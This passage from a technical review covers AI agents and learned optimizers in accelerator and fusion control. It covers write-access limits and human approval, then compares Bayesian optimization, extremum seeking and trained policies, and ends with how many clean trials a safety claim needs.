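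*Lightfall* (2026), which describes a control platform for X-ray beamlines, takes the same position. The platform's agent is not part of the equipment-protection or personnel-safety systems, which block an unsafe command whether it comes from a person or a language model.

The rules at each laboratory differ:

| System | What the agent may change | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| ALS Accelerator Assistant | Machine settings, through programs it writes | An operator approves write access |
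| Osprey on the APS accelerator | Listed channels, within a limit for each; so far, defined measurement procedures | Automatic checks; each installation sets its own write mode |
| BAIT MCP on APS beamlines | Beamline devices and scans | The connected agent program has to ask; BAIT MCP does not |
| Language models in Fermilab's plan | Nothing directly; they suggest answers and code | A person reviews and tests the output |

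In most of the APS accelerator work, agents only read data. In one case, an agent searched for the source of a 60-hertz movement of the beam and found one magnet power supply that fluctuated far more than the others. Staff have scheduled an inspection. When an agent controls the machine, it mainly runs an existing routine that scans a magnet and measures beam quality in the injector. The agent chooses the configuration but doesn't write the scan, so less can go wrong.

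BAIT MCP, a program that connects agents to APS beamlines, runs device changes and scans through a single slot, so an agent can't move a motor through it during a scan. It has no human approval step because its designers expect the agent program to provide one. Du and colleagues state that if the agent program doesn't, hardware will move without review. The single slot also can't block commands that an operator or another program sends by a different route.

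Two agents could give the accelerator conflicting commands. Osprey does not yet arbitrate between them, and Du and colleagues say this hasn't been a practical problem while write access is so restricted. For equipment that several programs can command, they recommend a lock that records which program has control, expires if that program fails, and lets an operator take control back. DIII-D's PACMAN detects conflicts but responds only by sending no command.

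### Routine use, trust and skill

Laboratories still automate much less than these demonstrations might suggest. *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (Reimann, Miyahara and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of participants at a September 2025 operations workshop, with 29 complete responses. The survey used a scale from 0, where operators do everything by hand, to 5, where nobody is needed for routine operation. Roughly a third of the accelerators were at level 1, which includes monitoring and assistance but no real automation. Only the LHC was at level 4, where people start and supervise automated procedures. No accelerator was at level 5, and no laboratory expected to reach it within about ten years.

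The scale is imprecise, since two people who independently rated the same accelerator differed by one level in four of six comparisons. Respondents most often named automatic tuning as the likely driver of further automation (62%), ahead of programs that run fixed sequences (45%) and feedback systems (31%). Language models were still marginal. The survey measures how much laboratories automate, but not whether operators trust the software or how often they override it.

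There is little published evidence on trust, and some of it comes from other industries. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) studied people using a reinforcement-learning aid in a control-room setting. Participants who trusted it more reacted faster and had lower pulse rates, which the paper interprets as a sign of less stress. Other results contradicted each other, and the paper calls for further investigation. The participants with more trust may also have reacted faster because they checked the advice less carefully.

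There is even less evidence on loss of skill. Operators at Fermilab may get some of their practice from tuning during their shifts. According to interviews in *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Digital Control System* (2023), they mostly tune when an experimenter asks or an alarm goes off, and otherwise decide how finely to adjust the machine. One said operators are pickier about tuning on quiet shifts. The later *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) reports interviews with 15 operators, eight of whom were new enough to need supervision. The interviewers asked about their work and its frustrations, not about AI.

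If an optimizer took over the optional tuning on quiet shifts, new operators would probably get less practice, but they would still have to tune by hand whenever it failed. A laboratory could measure the effect on their skill by timing operators on the same task, done by hand, before the optimizer enters routine use and again a year later.

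## Comparing the methods and testing a claim of safety

A laboratory that wants to automate a tuning or control job has to choose a method and then find out how often it fails. Few experiments compare methods on the same machine. Roussel and colleagues decline to give a general ranking of the algorithms because results depend on the task and each method's configuration.

### Choosing a method

Time per trial narrows the choice of method most. In *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing*, Bayesian optimization took 0.7 seconds on a laptop to choose a setting, and a trained policy took 0.0002 seconds. The difference hardly matters if the machine then needs 10 seconds to settle, but Bayesian optimization is too slow for a millisecond feedback loop.

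The choice of method also depends on the number of settings. Plain Bayesian optimization works well with about half a dozen, and the trust-region version handled about forty at LEIR. Physicists can often reduce the number before searching. At the ESRF, the light source in Grenoble, they grouped 256 magnets into 24 settings.

Drift makes standard Bayesian optimization less suitable for a job that runs all day, but it hardly matters in a ten-minute one. Reinforcement learning needs a fast simulator or a machine that tolerates bad trials. Anzalone adds that policies trained under varied conditions tend to handle equipment degradation better than classical controllers do.

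| Job | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| New or rare task, few settings, trials of seconds to minutes | Bayesian optimization |
| Same task every week, fast and accurate simulator | Trained policy |
| Settings already close to their best, slow drift | Extremum seeking |
| Commands every millisecond | Conventional feedback, or a policy with fixed limits around it |
| Cheap trials, few settings, no time to prepare | Nelder–Mead |

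If a trip would have serious consequences, the operator should first reduce the search range and step size, whichever algorithm they use. A safe set can add protection where losses rise smoothly and a safe starting point is available.

### Extremum seeking

Extremum seeking makes small, continuous oscillations in every setting and follows the response towards better values. It uses no model of the machine. In the version used at LANSCE, the proton accelerator at Los Alamos, the update for one setting x is

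xⱼ = xⱼ₋₁ + Δτ √(2αω) cos(ωτⱼ + κJⱼ₋₁).

Here J is the latest reading of the quantity to be minimized, such as beam loss. The step number is j, the time step is Δτ, and τⱼ = jΔτ. The oscillation has frequency ω, α sets its size, and κ sets how strongly J affects the oscillation.

If J stayed constant, the setting would swing by about √(2α/ω) to either side and go nowhere. Suppose instead that the loss rises as the setting increases. While the setting moves up, the rising loss advances the phase of the cosine, so the upward half of the cycle ends early. While it moves down, the falling loss delays the phase, so the downward half lasts longer. Each cycle therefore ends slightly lower than it began. When the oscillation is fast, the average setting X follows

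dX/dτ = −ακ J′(X),

which is gradient descent, although nobody has calculated a gradient. Each setting has its own frequency, so the algorithm can adjust several at once.

By the same equation, if the loss is ½(x − x*)² and the best setting x* drifts at a steady speed v, the average setting moves at the same speed but lags by v/(ακ). A larger κ shortens the lag but makes the phase more sensitive to noise.

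A cosine never exceeds 1, so no step can be larger than Δτ√(2αω). A wildly wrong reading can change the direction of a step but cannot make it exceed this limit. However, the setting never stops oscillating, so it needs room on both sides. The method can also settle in a poor local optimum.

Small steps can still add up to a bad setting. Williams, Scheinker and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Safe Extremum Seeking for Accelerators*, therefore added a constraint. They used a version that estimates gradients explicitly, by comparing each oscillation with the response. Let h be the remaining margin before a limit. The algorithm adds the smallest correction that keeps

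dh/dt ≥ −c h,

so the margin may shrink only in proportion to what is left, at a rate set by c. The guarantee is approximate, because the algorithm has to estimate the gradients. The paper recommends setting the limit early. If beam survival must never fall below 50%, for example, the user could define h as survival minus 60%.

The team tested the method on three steering magnets in a section of LANSCE where the beam's energy is 750,000 electronvolts, about a thousandth of its final value. They tuned the magnets by hand, then detuned them and started the algorithm. It recovered roughly the original beam and brought the current hitting a collimator close to the chosen limit of 0.5 milliamperes. This single run began outside the limit, so it shows that the method can recover from a bad setting but doesn't test whether a search that starts inside the limit stays there.

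### A policy against Bayesian optimization at ARES

*Reinforcement learning-trained optimisers and Bayesian optimisation for online particle accelerator tuning* (Kaiser, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest comparison on a real accelerator. The task at ARES was to adjust three quadrupoles and two steerers until the beam had a requested position and size on a screen. The error is the average difference from the requested values over two positions and two sizes, and a run reached the target if its error fell below 40 micrometres. The step counts below include only runs that reached the target.

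| Test | Method | Median final error (µm) | Reached target | Median steps to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 300 tasks | Random search | 460 | 0% | – |
| | Nelder–Mead | 270 | 1% | 56 |
| | Extremum seeking | 81 | 17% | 121 |
| | Bayesian optimization | 45 | 43% | 40 |
| | Trained policy | 4 | 92% | 7 |
| Simulation, aligned beam and limited camera view | Bayesian optimization | 23 | 85% | 33 |
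| | Trained policy | 4 | 95% | 6 |
| ARES, 22 tasks | Bayesian optimization | 44 | 45% | 45 |
| | Trained policy | 24 | 55% | 12 |

On the machine, the policy had the smaller error in 13 of the 22 tasks. If the two methods were equally good, the policy would win 13 or more tasks about 26% of the time. The two success rates correspond to 12 and 10 tasks. The evidence that the policy ended closer to the target is therefore weak, but it was much faster.

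Several conditions favoured Bayesian optimization. It had 75 steps per task, compared with 50 for the policy. The team also aligned the beam with the quadrupoles before each day's measurements, mainly because Bayesian optimization performs poorly if the beam starts off the screen. Without useful readings, it can only try settings until the beam reappears by chance, whereas the policy usually recovers the beam in a few steps.

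Of the two sets of simulations, the second matches the conditions at ARES better. Compared with that set, the median error of Bayesian optimization nearly doubled on the machine, and both methods' success rates fell by 40 percentage points. The smaller number of steps on the machine may explain part of these differences. Kaiser and colleagues describe the results of Bayesian optimization on the machine as almost identical to those in simulation, but that holds only for the first set.

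The team ran the other methods only in simulation. It tuned extremum seeking's parameters and Nelder–Mead's starting points on the same 300 tasks used for scoring, which should have helped both methods. But reaching a fixed target within 150 steps is a poor test of extremum seeking, whose main strength is following drift.

The 2023 preprint *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* tests drift in simulation. When the incoming beam changed suddenly at step 40, the policy restored the target in about as many steps as it had first needed. Bayesian optimization did not recover properly, because its 40 earlier readings came from the old beam. The policy also compensated when one quadrupole lost power, a failure that was not in its training. In rare cases it made the magnets oscillate around the target, and the team didn't know why.

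Neither method ever finished with a worse beam than it started with, but some of the more erratic changes to the magnet settings caused glitches in the magnets' power supplies. These changes came mainly from Bayesian optimization, which moved the settings back and forth more than the policy did.

A policy takes far more work to prepare than Bayesian optimization, but its median number of steps is 33 lower, which saves about 8 minutes if a trial takes 15 seconds. If the policy took 200 hours to develop, it would have to tune the machine about 1,450 times to save 200 hours. If an hour of beam time is worth ten hours of an engineer's time, about 145 uses would be enough. Kaiser and colleagues recommend a policy for a stable setup that needs frequent tuning, and Bayesian optimization for new machines, changed layouts and occasional jobs.

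The comparison used a basic form of Bayesian optimization without earlier data. In simulation, giving it 100 readings from a similar task improved its performance considerably, so the model-assisted methods now in use would probably narrow the gap.

### Bayesian optimization against extremum seeking at LANSCE

*Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* compares these two methods only in simulation. The algorithms adjusted the strength and phase of four accelerating structures while 88 settings further along the machine drifted. The time-varying version of Bayesian optimization gave recent readings more weight and halved its step limit every 50 iterations. A hybrid method used Bayesian optimization for the first 40 iterations and then switched to extremum seeking.

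The table gives the percentage of particles reaching the end, over ten runs of each method. The averages start after iteration 50. The last two columns give the level below which the worst 1% of results fell.

| Method | Average, cyclic drift | Average, steady drift | Worst 1%, cyclic | Worst 1%, steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings left alone | 76.7 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Bayesian optimization | 81.1 | 80.9 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
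| Extremum seeking | 82.7 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 75.7 |
| Hybrid | 82.4 | 82.2 | 75.1 | 78.7 |

Extremum seeking followed the drift slightly better than Bayesian optimization, but under cyclic drift it first moved the settings the wrong way and lost more beam than leaving them alone would have. The hybrid avoided most of that early loss. Unlike extremum seeking, Bayesian optimization had a model trained on 2,000 simulated settings. However, its shrinking steps may have stopped it from keeping up with the drift later, although the team found that it did better with them than without.

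On the accelerator, the team ran only the hybrid, once for each of six sets of earlier data, so the machine results can't show which of its two methods contributed more. Losses fell by a similar amount, about 25%, in all six runs. The team didn't report a run with the settings left alone, but drift is unlikely to have lowered the losses by such similar amounts six times. The LANSCE paper gives no count of beam trips.

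An earlier simulation in the paper, without drift, shows how noise can distort a comparison. Nelder–Mead appeared to find the best settings fastest. But when the team re-evaluated each method's average solution without measurement noise, Nelder–Mead's delivered 82.05% of the particles, while that of Bayesian optimization with a preference for small steps delivered 82.96%. If 75 readings of the same setting have a random error of 2 percentage points, the highest will typically be almost 5 points above the true value. A fair comparison therefore requires measuring each method's final setting again several times.

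### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A policy can give a bad command when the machine no longer resembles the one it trained on. Saxena and Scheinker (2026) of Los Alamos, in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, propose detecting such conditions and switching to extremum seeking. They have tested the detector only in simulation.

Their simulated beamline has 22 quadrupoles. A neural network compresses the beam's size and slope along the whole line into three numbers, z, and learns from 680,000 simulated profiles near a well-tuned setting. For familiar profiles, the three numbers should follow a standard normal distribution. The detector measures how far a new profile lies from the centre of that distribution:

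d² = z₁² + z₂² + z₃².

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which in general also corrects for the spread and correlation of the numbers. The policy sets the magnets if d² is below a threshold. Otherwise, extremum seeking takes over, starting from the policy's recommended setting. A profile with z = (1, 2, 2) has d = 3, and one with z = (3, 4, 1) has d = 5.1.

To create unfamiliar conditions, Saxena and Scheinker moved one magnet along the beamline by up to a metre. The distance was roughly 2 to 4 for familiar profiles and rose to between 5 and 6 for the largest movements. They didn't report how often a chosen threshold would raise a false alarm or miss a real change. They also left to future work tests of the complete system, in which the detector switches controllers during operation.

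A real quadrupole is unlikely to move by a metre, and smaller changes would be harder to detect. The detector also uses beam readings at 4,000 points, far more than a real beamline could provide. Its training profiles all came from small changes around one good setting, whereas the policy trained on a wider range of beams. The detector could therefore reject conditions that the policy handles well. The fallback, extremum seeking, is also risky because it can start by moving the wrong way.

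### How many clean trials a safety claim needs

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
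|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Ten trials without a failure therefore can't rule out a failure rate of one in four. With one failure in ten trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 39%.

Haj Tahar and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can control a real machine "in a safe, interpretable, and operationally meaningful way". Their policy ran for three nights on Injector 2 without triggering an interlock. If the nights are treated as independent trials with equal risk, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of an interlock is still 63% per night.

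The definition of failure matters as much as the number of failures. Kaiser, Lauscher and Eichler (2025), in *Large language models for human-machine collaborative particle accelerator tuning through natural language*, ran several methods nine times each on the simulated ARES task. Bayesian optimization, extremum seeking and a trained policy succeeded every time, which gives an upper bound of 28% on each method's failure rate. But the nine runs covered only three tasks, with three random seeds each. If the outcome depends mostly on the task, the bound is closer to 63%. A run counted as a success if it improved the beam by at least 40 micrometres. By this standard, the language model GPT-4 Turbo also succeeded in all nine runs, although its average final error was 962 micrometres, compared with 16 for the trained policy.

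The lower the baseline disruption rate, the more shots a team needs to show that a controller improves on it. To show with 95% confidence that a controller disrupts less often than the 38% recorded on EXL-50U, a team would need 7 shots without a disruption. Against JET's rate of about 4%, it would need 74.

### Short windows, selected shots and low power

The formula treats every trial as a full-length, typical job at normal power. Many tests are shorter, easier or gentler than that.

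For short tests, it is better to bound the failure rate per second. If failures are equally likely at any moment, seeing none in a total time t gives an upper bound of about 3/t. The seven EXL-50U shots with published error comparisons add up to 0.7 seconds under the policy, so the bound is 4.3 failures per second. A controller that failed at that rate would lose the plasma within one second almost every time. The policy may be far better, but 0.7 seconds of testing can't show it. Each test was also too short to reveal failures that take longer to develop, such as the slow rise in coil current that ended a shot on EAST after two seconds.

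Selection can happen before or after a shot. Late takeover, as on DIII-D, selects shots that have already survived to the point of takeover. Dropping shots afterwards is worse. Suppose a team runs 15 shots, loses 3, excludes those 3 and two others as unrepresentative, and reports 10 clean shots. Readers would calculate an upper bound of 26% on the loss rate, while the full record gives 44%. Some exclusions are fair, such as when an unrelated power supply fails, but the team should write the exclusion rule before the experiment and report the excluded shots.

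Low beam power reduces the damage from a bad setting but can also make the setting harder to detect. A setting that loses 0.1% of a 20-microampere beam loses 20 nanoamperes, which is below Injector 2's warning level of 30 nanoamperes at extraction. At 2 milliamperes, the same fraction is 2,000 nanoamperes. The beam also behaves differently at high current. A clean low-power test is a sensible first step, but it doesn't bound the trip rate at full power.

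### The main hardware tests

For tokamaks, the table counts disruptions as trips. "Not reported" means the published account gives no count, which is not the same as zero.

| Machine and method | Conditions | Trials | Trips | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPA, safe Bayesian optimization | Production current, 16 magnets | 3 runs | 1 | CMA-ES: 1 trip in 1 run |
| SuperKEKB, Bayesian optimization | Physics operation, small allowed range | 12 sessions | 0 | Efficiency before tuning |
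| ARES, policy and Bayesian optimization | At most 30 picocoulombs, 154 MeV | 22 tasks each | Not reported | Each other |
| LANSCE, hybrid with extremum seeking | Very small steps, narrow range | 6 runs | Not reported | Loss before tuning |
| LANSCE, safe extremum seeking | Low-energy section, 3 magnets | 1 run | Not reported | Settings before detuning |
| Injector 2, policy in training | 1.4 kW | 5 listed runs | 88 | Operators: 13 in 4 changes, at higher current |
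| Injector 2, policy overnight | Learning switched off | 3 nights | 0 | None |
| HL-3, magnet policy | At most 0.4 s of control | 6 shots | Frequent after handback in the first campaign, none in the second | PID, for precision |
| DIII-D, magnet policy for missing sensors | No sensor failed during the shots | 2 shots | Not reported | Standard controller, in simulation |
| DIII-D, heating policy | ITER-like plasma | 4 shots | 2, one from an unrelated fault | 2 conventional shots, 1 disruption |
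| EAST, magnet policy | Coil currents missing from training | At least 3 shots | 2 coil-current trips | No PID figures |
| EXL-50U, vertical position policy | 0.1 s compared per shot | 7 shots | None in the windows | PID, just before takeover |

The rows can't be ranked against one another. A trip at HIPA stopped a beam at production current, while many of the trips at Injector 2 may have come from an added software layer, with the beam at a hundredth of its usual current. ARES carries little risk of damage in any case, because a 30-picocoulomb bunch at 154 million electronvolts has an energy of about 5 thousandths of a joule, whereas LANSCE's full beam can deliver 800,000 joules every second.

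### Credit for a clean record

A run may have no trips because of the hardware or the limits people set, rather than because of the learned controller. At SuperKEKB, a random search within the operators' range of harmless settings might also have caused no aborts. Williams and colleagues point out that separate systems at LANSCE stop the beam if radiation spikes or too much current is lost.

Suppose an optimizer proposes 20 bad settings and fixed limits block 19 of them, so the record shows only one trip. If the laboratory later widens the limits because the optimizer seems safe, the other 19 settings may cause trips too. To separate the optimizer's behavior from the protection the limits provide, a team can log every command before the limits apply, then count the blocked commands, warnings and trips. It can also run a simple search for comparison, as Kirschner and colleagues did with CMA-ES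 at HIPA.

Most of these teams tested methods they had built or adapted, which is normal for new equipment, and several reported results that weakened their own case. But a team knows its own method best and usually spends more time on it. At ARES, the same group trained the policy and configured Bayesian optimization. Many of the group's earlier policies had worked well in simulation but sometimes failed completely on the accelerator. The group reports these failures without saying how many there were, and the 22 published tasks cover only the policy that worked.

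Unpublished failures can distort the evidence further. Suppose 20 teams each test a controller three times, and every controller has a 30% chance of failing in each run. About seven teams will see no failures. If only those seven publish, readers will find 21 clean runs and calculate an upper bound of 13% on the failure rate, less than half the true rate. Nobody knows how many failed tests of learned controllers remain unpublished.

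A laboratory can avoid much of this by fixing the limits, the number of trials and the definition of failure in advance. Specialists in each method can configure it before the test. Operators can then run the methods in random order and publish every run, including those they stopped early.
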